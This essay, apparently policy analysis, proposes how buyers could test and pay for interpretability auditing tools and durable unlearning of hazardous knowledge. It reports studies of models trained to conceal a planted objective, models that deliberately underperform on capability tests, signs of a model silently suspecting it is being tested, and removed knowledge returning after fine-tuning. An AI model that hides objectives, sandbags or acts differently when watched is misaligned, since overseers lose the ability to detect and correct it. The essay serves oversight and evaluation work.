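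Sparse autoencoders also did badly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which compared probes built on their features with ordinary probes across a large set of data. Earlier work had reported an advantage for the autoencoders, but it disappeared against stronger baselines. Some of the researchers' own early results had also favoured autoencoders until they added a proper comparison. These experiments tested how well a probe recognises concepts that researchers have already labelled. An auditor would mainly want an autoencoder to reveal concepts nobody thought to label, so the results are weaker evidence against that use, but they show how easily a weak comparison can make a tool look better than it is.

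Some benchmark scores are themselves unreliable. *SAEBench* (2025) covers several abilities of an autoencoder because researchers had been concentrating on one trade-off, between using few features and accurately reconstructing the model's activity. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of SAEBench's measures by rerunning them with different random seeds, tracking them through training, and checking most of them against the right answer on synthetic data. Two failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them. On some settings, their scores fell as the autoencoder received more training. Only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish four similar autoencoder designs, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction.

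Reconstruction accuracy isn't a safe substitute for checking whether a tool has found the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from features they had chosen and found that one type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise, without learning those features. If a buyer paid for high scores on such measures, a supplier could earn the money with a lucky random seed or a better way to fit noise.

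FAS, which lists advance market commitments among the ways the US government could fund interpretability, calls work on standard metrics "potentially premature". I agree that it may be too early to base payment on such metrics. Faithfulness tests are still useful as a spot check. The certifier could take a few of the tool's findings, disable the parts of the model the tool identified, and reject the tool if the model's behaviour doesn't change.

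### Does the tool help an auditor?

Researchers study whether interpretability tools work by running auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to do whatever automated graders reward and to conceal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams discovered it. The teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, so their success doesn't show how much any one tool contributed. The game also included no models without a planted objective, so it doesn't show how often the teams would have reported one that wasn't there.

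Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. The agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, or nearly 900 audits per set. After each audit it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if at least one was correct.

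With only a chat window, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool that used a second model to write prompts raised this to 58%. None of the top three tools used the target model's internals.

The five tools that read or altered a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession. One tool that pushed models towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the models confessed to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

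One of the planted behaviours was a bias against AI regulation. In one group of models, the agent found it in 1 of 16 audits with the chat window, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with varied prompts from a second model. A seller could make the autoencoder look good by comparing it only with the chat window. An acceptance test therefore needs to compare the tool with the best cheap alternative.

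Good evidence doesn't always lead to a correct diagnosis. In a model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. So a test can only measure a tool together with the person or agent using it.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what an interpretability tool contributes from what an auditor could learn by asking the model. They trained 720 copies of a small model to follow hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some copies were trained to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some had no training in explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a copy's decisions and had to predict others, with or without the output of an interpretability tool.

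When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. With the other models, tools that trace a decision back to the facts that influenced it improved accuracy by three to five percentage points, and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove that the best possible gain in accuracy from a tool is at most

√(I/2)

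where I is the information about the model's answer that the tool adds to what the auditor already has. If the model would have revealed everything when asked, I is zero and so is the gain. A demonstration on a model that readily confesses says nothing about the tool.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested for false alarms as well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a blue team tried to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. The red team supplied two such models and three that did not underperform deliberately, and could give any of them odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly and had wrongly flagged all three that were not underperforming. With another 80 hours and permission to train the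 models, it classified two correctly. A probe for deception detected one of the underperforming models, but the harmless habits also triggered it.

Five models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, and the red team was trying to cause false alarms. But the blue team spent 32 hours per model in the first phase, close to the 40-hour limit in the draft profile, and its false-alarm rate was still far above 5%.

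### Would it find a problem nobody planted?

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The software it describes looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the software renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the mistakes.

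Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The agent could use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity) or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes that activity in plain text. With any of the three tools, the agent predicted no better than it did by reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for agents from three developers, and it didn't change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to optimise the prompts. The result is more convincing because Karvonen led the work on activation oracles and his three co-authors helped to develop the natural-language autoencoder.

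They suggest that planted behaviours are easier to spot because the training leaves something out of place. If a model is keeping a secret word, for example, the tool may detect that word when nothing in the conversation relates to it. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the conversation, and the auditor needs to find the link between cause and mistake. The natural-language autoencoder's output included that link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. However, the agent could only read the model's activity, not alter it, and anyone with access to the model could have answered the question by making the edit. Harder cases, where no such edit exists, remain untested.

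Developers already use interpretability tools to find the causes of unexpected model behavior. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

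Nobody had planted this problem, and the researchers confirmed its cause independently. But Claude Opus could guess the cause in each of the four published cases when Karvonen and colleagues gave it only a description of the behaviour. So nobody has shown that the tool beat an informed guess. The tool could still be useful, because a tidy description written afterwards is easier to work from than a confusing transcript in the middle of an audit.

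Anthropic also used the tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. No one can check a model's unstated suspicions directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the tool's reports varied as expected. It reported suspicion more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. However, the tool invents details, such as a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's published reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 use interpretability on similar questions, mostly with caveats about how far to trust it.

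The competition in Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* programme is partly a planted test and partly a natural one. The red teams presumably know the behaviours in advance, but these include excessive deference to users and knowingly harmful advice, which already occur in released models. A good result there should therefore be more relevant to real audits than a good result on a secret word.

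### An acceptance test

The certifier could prepare 20 models, each with a different planted objective. Auditors would use the tool to examine each model and name at most one objective for it. With ten guesses per model, as in *AuditBench*, they would raise false alarms on nearly every model with no planted objective. The tool would pass if the auditors identified the planted objective in at least 16 models.

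If the true detection rate is p and each audit is independent, the chance of finding exactly k objectives is

C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from 20. For a tool that finds 60% of objectives, the chance is 3.5% for 16, 1.2% for 17, 0.3% for 18, and less than 0.1% for 19 and 20 together. The total is about 5%. The same sum for other detection rates gives:

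| True detection rate | Chance of finding 16 or more |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

The test separates a 60% tool from a 90% tool well, but the draft profile set the minimum at 70%, and a tool that exactly met that minimum would fail about three times in four. Lowering the pass mark to 12 would let it pass 89% of the time, but a 60% tool would then pass 60% of the time. Telling 60% from 70% reliably takes about 150 models. At the profile's limits of 40 expert hours and $20,000 of computing per audit, that would take 6,000 hours and $3 million. It is cheaper to keep the pass mark at 16 out of 20 and tell suppliers that they need a tool that finds about 90%.

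Twenty models also give a buyer little evidence of how well a tool detects objectives planted by each method. If four methods are used on five models each, a tool that finds only 40% of the objectives planted by one method would still find at least three out of five about a third of the time. A buyer who wants to enforce a minimum detection rate for each method needs more models.

Retakes weaken the test too. A 60% tool that gets three attempts, each on fresh models, has about a 15% chance of passing at least once. The contract should limit attempts or raise the pass mark for later ones.

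The certifier should mix in at least 20 clean models without telling the auditors how many there are. If the rule allows two false alarms, a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 5% passes 92% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% passes 21% of the time. Twenty clean models are too few to show with 95% confidence that a tool meets the 5% limit, which would take 59 clean models with no false alarms.

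False alarms matter a great deal if hidden objectives are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 real models have a hidden objective. A tool that finds 90% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate will correctly flag 45 models and wrongly flag about 48, so more than half its alarms will be false.

The clean models need as much extra training as the others, but on harmless material. Otherwise a tool could pass by detecting recent training. Some clean models should also have strange but harmless habits, like those in the sandbagging game. Any model may have real faults that nobody planted, as Sheshadri and colleagues warn about their own models, so the certifier should investigate an unexpected finding before counting it as a false alarm.

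Finally, a second group of auditors should examine the same models for the same amount of time, using the best available methods other than the tool. If this group found 12 objectives and the group with the tool found 16, the difference could easily be chance. Even if the tool made no difference, the group using it would come out ahead by at least that much about 15% of the time. Reliably detecting a true improvement in the success rate from 60% to 80% takes about 70 audits per group. This would take a lot of human labour, so AI agents could do most of the comparison and human auditors could do a smaller version of it. Repeated audits of one model tend to succeed or fail together, so adding new objectives is more informative than repeating audits.

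### Planted and natural objectives

One objection to this test is that its objectives are artificial, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives it good support. The researchers used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food, in 61 small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, how easily interpretability tools found a quirk depended strongly on the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when they were blended into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise, and usually much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model.

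The certifier can use several methods to plant behaviours in its test models, including the methods that have proved hardest for existing tools. It can also check the quality of those models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checking that a model shows the intended behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and has natural-looking outputs and internal activity.

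The buyer could also test the tool on behaviour that nobody planted in the model. An investigation with Karvonen and colleagues' software costs only $1 to $2, so the certifier could afford to produce hundreds of questions about such behaviour, with verified answers. None of the tools they tried would earn anything on these questions today, so the questions would work better as the basis for a bonus than as a condition of payment. The certifier could also seal the tool's reports on a few ordinary models, with extra payment for those that later experiments confirm.

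Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that struggles with simple planted rules is unlikely to manage a real audit. That seems right for their rules, but objectives that arise naturally in training aren't always harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that a red team can hide a behaviour better than training would by accident. The contract should therefore cover only the tool's ability to find the kinds of objective planted in the test, not hidden objectives in general.

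### Suppliers who train on the test

A supplier could also tune its tool to the test models. To guard against this, the certifier should build new models for each test, keep them secret, run the tool on its own computers, and tell a failed supplier its score but not which objectives it missed. At least one of the methods used to plant objectives in the models should be new to the supplier. Szablewski and colleagues' work suggests that a certifier wouldn't run out of methods quickly.

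The certifier can also compare a tool's scores on the public practice models and the secret ones. A tool that finds 18 of 20 objectives in the practice models but only 9 of 20 in the secret ones is probably overfitted to the practice models. The main drawback of keeping the test models secret is that outside researchers can't inspect the test before the supplier takes it. The certifier could publish each set of models once it has finished with them.

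### Who deserves the credit

A very skilled auditor might find most of the objectives with any tool, or without one. This isn't a problem if the buyer is purchasing finished audits from the supplier, because it can pay for the combined result of the auditor's skill and the tool, provided that the people who took the test also do the paid work. If the buyer is purchasing a tool for other auditors to use, the supplier's own staff shouldn't take the test. The certifier should recruit independent auditors, randomly assign them to work with or without the tool, and give the supplier a fixed time to train those who will use it.

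An AI agent is a more consistent auditor than a person, but agents improve quickly. A better agent might need the tool less, because it asks better questions, or benefit from it more, because it can use evidence that a weaker agent couldn't. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may depend less on how developers package a tool. The contract could specify at signing which agent will decide payment, so the supplier knows what it has to beat. The certifier could also publish a second result using the best agent available at the time of the test. If the gain disappears with the newer agent, the supplier still gets paid, but auditors will know that they no longer need the tool.

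## Certified unlearning and the risk that removed knowledge returns

A seller of unlearning has to show that knowledge is missing from a model and will stay missing after other people modify it, whereas an auditor who finds a hidden objective can point to it. Mathematical certification solves part of this problem, for individual training records in fairly simple models. Removal of hazardous knowledge from a large language model is harder to certify, so the buyer has to rely mostly on testing the model and withholding some of the payment.

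### What a certificate guarantees

Exact unlearning means retraining a model without the data to be removed, which takes a lot of computation. Suppose a hospital has trained a model on 100,000 patient records and one patient withdraws. Retraining on the other 99,999 gives a model that her record can't have influenced. Splitting the data reduces the computation needed. If the hospital had trained 20 small models on 5,000 records each and combined their predictions, it would need to retrain only one of them.

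Certified removal is a shortcut with a limit on how much the result can differ from retraining. The definition comes from Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Call the training data D, the record x, the training algorithm A and the removal method M. Training involves random choices, so A could produce many different models from the same data. M achieves ε-certified removal if, for every set T of possible models,

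e^(−ε) ≤ P[M(A(D), D, x) is in T] ÷ P[A(D without x) is in T] ≤ e^ε

The numerator is the chance of getting a model in T by training on everything and then removing x. The denominator is the chance of getting such a model by training without x. If ε is zero, the two chances are always equal, and removal is as good as retraining.

Suppose an attacker obtains the hospital's model and thinks it equally likely that the hospital removed the patient's record or never had it. With an ε of 0.1, nothing in the model can raise the attacker's confidence in either possibility above 52.5%. With an ε of 1 the limit is 73%, and with an ε of 5 it is over 99%, so a certificate with a large ε guarantees very little.

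The (ε, δ) version allows a small chance of failure:

P[M(A(D), D, x) is in T] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D without x) is in T] + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. Roughly, δ is the maximum chance of breaking the ε limit.

A model's parameters can end up close to those of a retrained model and still reveal that a removed record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each training record has its own weight, which stays at zero if the record was never in the data. A removal method that shrinks a weight from 3 to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the record was there.

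Guo and colleagues developed a method for linear classifiers that moves the parameters in one step to roughly where retraining without the removed records would have put them. A small error usually remains, which the developer hides by adding random noise to the training objective during the original training. A seller therefore can't normally offer this certificate for a model already trained without the noise. The possible error grows in proportion to the number of records removed, so a given amount of noise covers a limited number of removals before the developer has to retrain.

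### Which models can have one

Most of the early certificates are for simple models. Removing a record is trivial for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each new case with stored ones. *Certified Data Removal in Sum-Product Networks* (2022) covers a class of probability models built from sums and products. Neural networks are harder because their training has no single best solution for a removal step to approximate.

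More recent work has extended certificates to new kinds of model and loosened the definition. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) covers models with many parameters relative to their data, but its guarantee holds only for most datasets. If 1% of datasets may be exceptions, a buyer would want to know whether its own is one of them. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites Rewind-to-Delete, a 2025 certified unlearning method for nonconvex functions, which include those used to train neural networks.

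*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) objects to defining unlearning by comparison with a retrained model, because an outsider generally can't audit that comparison when nobody has the retrained model. It instead proposes a test of statistical independence that a tester could run on the model's outputs. This is attractive for a purchase contract because the certifier wouldn't have to pay for a second training run.

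Most certificates don't transfer to language models, so these models need a looser approach. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that researchers developed nearly all unlearning methods that come with proofs for models that sort inputs into categories, not for models that generate text. They add that methods which guarantee removal by restructuring training can't be applied to a model that has already been trained, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

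Developers of language models therefore use approximate unlearning, which usually comes with no proof. One common method trains the model to do badly on the unwanted text while still doing well on other text. Another trains it to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text, and a third scrambles its internal activity when that text appears. Researchers then ask the model questions about the removed subject and count the right answers.

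### Why the finished model can't prove it

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a certifier can't confirm from a model's parameters alone that a developer has removed a particular record. A model learns in small steps, and each step averages the corrections computed from a batch of records. Many different batches have nearly the same average, so if one step used the record, another batch without it would often have moved the parameters to almost the same place. The finished model is therefore consistent with training either with or without the record, and the developer could claim to have unlearned it without changing anything.

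A training log doesn't prove which data the developer used, because the developer keeps the log and could enter the substitute batch. The altered log would pass inspection, since the inspector must tolerate small differences in results between computers. Thudi and colleagues prove that a close enough substitute becomes more likely as batches get bigger. They also found near-exact substitutes for single training steps of a small network that reads handwritten digits. This falls far short of forging a language model's whole training history, and they accept that a stricter log might defeat their particular method. But they expect stricter logs to start an arms race between forgers and inspectors.

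If other records would have had the same effect, the withdrawn one arguably revealed little. Thudi and colleagues themselves say that this looks like a form of privacy, which might satisfy the patient. A buyer who is paying for removal still needs to know that the seller did the work.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can only support the claim that it used a particular algorithm, even if its method has a mathematical certificate. Someone must therefore check that the certified algorithm is the one that ran. For a purchase commitment, the certifier should run the seller's software itself, or watch it run, and keep its own record of the input data. Thudi and colleagues see promise in verifiable computation, which proves that a given program ran on given inputs. They warn that it would also need controls on where the data came from, because otherwise a developer could run the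 correct program on substituted records.

### Removing records and removing an ability

Even a perfect certificate of unlearning would not show whether the model can do the dangerous thing. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing data from a model from suppressing certain outputs, and argue that doing one does not achieve the other. They illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's own photographs from Disney World.

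Hazardous knowledge is even harder to confine. Bogen and colleagues observe that a person can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course. Removing the whole course would remove too much, while removing only papers on toxic molecules might not be enough. A user can also put the missing information in the prompt, and the model may then reason about it as if it had never been removed.

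*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a review of the field by Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), reaches similar conclusions. They think unlearning is most viable for privacy. Using it to control a model's abilities is harder because the model may rebuild a removed ability from harmless knowledge. Removal can also create blind spots. For example, a model that has lost its knowledge of software vulnerabilities may no longer recognise and avoid them. And when developers make several removals in a row, each starts from a model that the previous one slightly damaged.

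A guarantee that data has been removed can therefore be true but useless to the buyer. The standard collection of texts for removing hazardous biology from models contains 24,453 documents. A seller could truthfully certify that it had removed every one of them even if the model could still infer the same facts from other sources. The buyer's specification should instead state what the treated model must be unable to do and how hard testers may try to make it do so. Test results would then show whether the model meets that requirement, while the certificate would cover only the removal process. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) similarly suggests adding test results to a certificate, particularly when removal is only approximate.

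### How long removal lasts

Many researchers have found that a model quickly recovers unlearned knowledge when someone trains it further. An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an otherwise identical model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were practically the same on both languages. Judged by its answers, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when they gave both models the same further training in Korean, the imitator learned the language much faster than the English-only model. They found the same result when they tried to remove multiplication and division.

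Lee and colleagues also trained a blank model to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. That suggested a treatment in which the developer applies ordinary unlearning, then trains a blank model to imitate the result. Developers already use this kind of training, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their models. The blank model picks up the unlearned model's behaviour but not its traces of the removed knowledge.

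Training a blank model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues designed a cheaper version that damages the unlearned model's parameters by an adjustable amount and then repairs it by imitation. More damage makes the removal last better but costs more to repair. They measure durability by how well each model performs the removed skill after further training:

(score of treated model − score of unlearned-only model) ÷ (score of model trained without the data − score of unlearned-only model)

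Suppose that after the same further training, an ordinary unlearned model answers 60% of the hazardous questions, a model trained without the material answers 30%, and the treated model answers 36%. The durability is (36 − 60) ÷ (30 − 60), or 0.8. A durability of 0 means the extra treatment had no effect, and 1 means it worked as well as retraining without the material.

At its strongest setting, the method matched retraining while using 60–80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining requires the developer to sort all of it. Lee and colleagues got these results on models they had built for the purpose. They also tested the method on Google's Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary model with about 2 billion parameters, using questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The removal lasted longer than with ordinary unlearning, but the model scored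 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they used too little text for the repair, only 0.015% as much as in the model's original training. A developer with more computing could test this.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out of models entirely. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out documents on biology that could help with weapons as well as medicine. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier reviewed some of them. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents, and filtering added less than 1% to the computing used for training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on one form of the hazardous biology test.

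O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this substantially, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. In earlier studies, a few hundred steps or fewer undid such safeguards.

Even more worrying for a buyer, the added safeguards quickly became ineffective when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, though the filtered models were unaffected. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents might therefore bring the removed knowledge back without meaning to or noticing.

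Filtering also has limits, because the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. A safeguard added after training helped, but every combination of defences failed when testers both trained the model further and put the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model with a search tool may give little extra help, since the user could run the search without it. This is less reassuring if the user needs the model to explain the results.

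These experiments suggest that durable removal requires rebuilding much of the model, since the low-compute treatments applied to finished models failed. The evidence comes from small models, though. Llama 3 405B has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the largest model that O'Brien and colleagues trained, and a larger model may be better at inferring what the filter removed.

So a contract also shouldn't require unlearning. Filtering lasted best in these experiments, and it isn't unlearning, because the model never learns the material. A buyer should be willing to pay for any method that leaves the finished model without the ability, including filtering the data before training. For a model that already exists, distillation after unlearning looks like the best option.

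### What the warranty should cover

Carbon dioxide can leak out of a reservoir by itself, but knowledge removed from a model returns only when someone modifies the model or finds a better way to extract it. A warranty therefore has to specify how much recovery effort it covers, by setting a budget for the testers.

The budget could limit the number of training steps, the amount of text, the computing cost and the hours of expert time. The 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used would be a reasonable starting point. Their run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so even at $5 an hour per chip the test would cost less than $200. A determined group could spend far more, so a buyer who fears such a group should set a larger budget.

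The budget has a natural upper limit, because with enough text and computing anyone can teach hazardous biology to a model that has never seen any, and it would be unfair to call that a reversal. The certifier should therefore give the same further training to a reference model that never had the material. The seller would be in breach only if the treated model learned the material clearly faster than the reference model, as measured by the durability formula of Lee and colleagues. A full-sized reference model would cost as much as the training run that the buyer wanted to avoid repeating. The developer could instead train a pair of small models, one with the material and one without, though the seller might then argue that the results don't carry over to larger models.

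The test questions need as much care as the training. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. They discarded the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. Even on those, a model that guesses at random will usually score between 22% and 28%, so a contract shouldn't treat 27% as a sign that knowledge has returned. The certifier should also keep its questions secret, as with the planted objectives in the audit test.

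Removed knowledge can also return without further training. The review by Barez and colleagues also lists whether removal holds when a tester rephrases the questions, whether it withstands adversarial attacks, and whether the model keeps its other abilities. A buyer should also test removal after compression, which often rounds the model's parameters and may undo a treatment that changed them only slightly.

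The terms should depend on whether users can download the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the parameters on its own computers, so it can monitor requests, block some of them and replace the model. Bogen and colleagues note that these safeguards can't accompany a downloadable, or open-weight, model. Nobody can recall copies of the model once people have downloaded them.

| Term | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
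| --- | --- | --- |
| Main test | Before launch | Before publication, with a larger budget |
| What testers may do | Question the model, give it documents, and use any customisation service the developer sells | All of this, plus further training and compression |
| The developer's own filters | Count towards the result | Don't count, because users can remove them |
| Retests | Every six months and after each update | Every six months, on the published version |
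| If the knowledge returns | The seller has 30 days to repair the model and keeps its money if it succeeds | The seller treats the next version free of charge but loses the money held back |
| Length of warranty | Until the developer withdraws the model, up to 24 months | 24 months |

Updates matter most for hosted models. If training on encyclopedia articles can undo a safeguard, so can a routine update by the developer, who may not tell the seller about it. The contract should require the developer to notify the seller and allow a retest. If the developer doesn't do both, or trains the model on the removed material, the seller shouldn't be liable.

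Filtered models can still use sensitive information supplied in their context, but this weakness is less of a problem on a hosted service and could even be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could let trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, connect the model to a database of sensitive material that other users can't reach. The warranty should not cover what the model does with information the developer deliberately supplied.

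Making the seller liable for methods of recovering removed knowledge that were unknown at delivery would expose it to a risk it can't estimate, but excluding them would leave a warranty that covers little that the first test didn't. A reasonable compromise is to let the certifier use new methods in retests, within the original budget, but limit the seller's loss to the money held back. Outside researchers could report reversals to the certifier for a reward. They should do so in confidence, because a published report could help someone restore the knowledge in every copy of the model.

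### A holdback of $5 million

With a holdback, part of the price stays in escrow, so the buyer doesn't have to recover it from a seller that may have gone out of business. Suppose the buyer agrees to pay $10 million for a treated model, half on acceptance and half after 24 months if the knowledge hasn't returned. If there is a 2% chance of a reversal each month, the chance of getting through all 24 months is 0.98^24, or about 62%. On average the seller receives

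$5 million + 0.62 × $5 million ≈ $8.1 million

If the monthly chance that the removed knowledge returns is 0.5%, the seller has an 89% chance of getting through the 24 months and receives about $9.4 million on average. These monthly rates are invented. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers mostly test models immediately after unlearning, so there is little evidence for choosing better rates.

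The seller of the sturdier product therefore receives about $1.35 million more. That deters weak sellers only if sturdiness costs less than that to add, which seems unlikely. Suppose the developer spent $10 million on training the model. A treatment like the strongest one that Lee and colleagues tested would use 60–80% as much computing as the training did and cost about $7 million, while a quick fine-tuning treatment might cost $1 million. On average, the seller of the quick treatment would make about $7.1 million and the seller of the sturdy one about $2.4 million. Both would take the contract, and a seller with a choice of methods would pick the weaker one.

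Holding back more of the money doesn't solve the problem. If the buyer held back the entire $10 million, the weak seller would still receive $6.2 million on average and the sturdy one $8.9 million. That $2.7 million gap is less than half the $6 million difference in their costs. Extending the warranty to four years, with half the price held back, would increase the gap from $1.35 million to only about $2 million.

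A larger or longer holdback also hurts the honest seller. To a start-up that must pay its investors 15% a year, $5 million in two years is worth about $3.8 million today. Under the original terms, the delay costs the sturdy seller about $1.1 million, nearly twice what it expects to lose through reversals. The buyer could release a quarter of the holdback every six months, but this would reduce the gap between the two sellers to about $0.9 million. Paying the seller the interest on the escrow account would help without reducing its incentive.

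The acceptance test is a much stronger deterrent. The weak treatments in the 2025 experiments failed early in a test that takes less than a day. If the certifier's test rejects the quick treatment nine times out of ten, its seller can expect to receive only about $0.8 million, which doesn't cover the seller's costs. Even a test that rejected it 60% of the time would make the sturdy treatment more profitable than the quick one, provided the sturdy one always passed.

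If the acceptance test is good, the holdback just needs to cover recovery methods discovered after delivery, but this works only if someone keeps looking for them. If testers notice only half of all reversals, the gap between the two sellers shrinks to about $0.8 million, and a seller might prefer a treatment whose failures are hard to spot. The buyer should therefore set aside money for retests and rewards when it signs the contract.

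A new discovery could also restore the removed knowledge in every model that a seller has treated with the same method. A seller with ten contracts might then lose ten holdbacks in one month, so buffer pools and insurance like those used in carbon markets would give it little protection. Buyers may want to limit how many models depend on a single method, even if it is the best one available.

The contract should also say where forfeited money goes. If it returns to the buyer, the buyer gains $5 million whenever a retest finds a reversal, and sellers will suspect that the tests are biased. The buyer could instead commit in advance to spending the money on treating the developer's next model with a different method.

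## Who certifies delivery

The certifier decides whether the supplier gets paid. Under the unlearning warranty, it decides every six months whether the supplier keeps the money held back. Long before delivery, it writes the test procedure, trains the test models and locks away the answers. Once the supplier says the product is ready, the certifier gets access to the models, runs the test, and signs a statement naming the version that passed and the models it passed on. It also hears complaints about the result.

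A slow certifier can ruin a start-up, which earns nothing from a finished tool until someone tests it. The contract should set a deadline for certification, perhaps 60 days after the developers grant access.

### Who pays the certifier

Frontier's suppliers propose a credit issuer, and the buyer can reject it. In many other markets, the company under inspection hires the inspector, and an inspector that gives failing results loses clients. Letting the buyer hire the certifier doesn't fully solve the problem, because a funder that regrets its commitment would want a fail, and one that has promised its donors a success would want a pass.

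The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they hired and paid. Audit firms could lose their licences for filing false reports, and they couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while an honest one cost roughly 40,000 at the textile plants that dominated the sample, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

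The trial covered 473 plants and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new auditing system for two years. In that system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of the findings. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

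Under the old system, 29% of audit reports wrongly showed a reading within the legal limit, often just within it. Such reports were 80% less common under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

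Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, the trial can't show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, so an honest report had consequences. Under a purchase commitment, a failed test also has a consequence, because the buyer doesn't pay.

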